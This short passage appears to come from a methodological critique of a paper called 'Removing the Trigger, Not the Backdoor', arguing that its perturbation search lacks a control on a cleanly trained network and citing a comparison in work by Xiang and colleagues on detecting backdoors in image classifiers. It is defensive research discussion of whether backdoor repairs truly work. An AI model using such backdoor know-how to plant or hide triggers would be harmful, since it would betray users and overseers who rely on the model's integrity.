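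*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* does not report a control that runs the same search on a network trained only on clean data. The perturbation search by Xiang and colleagues includes a similar comparison, because it measures each pair of classes against the other pairs in the same network and requires one change to work on most of a class. A single change that still worked on many pictures after the repair would be much stronger evidence that the backdoor had survived. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* leaves the search for such a change to future work.
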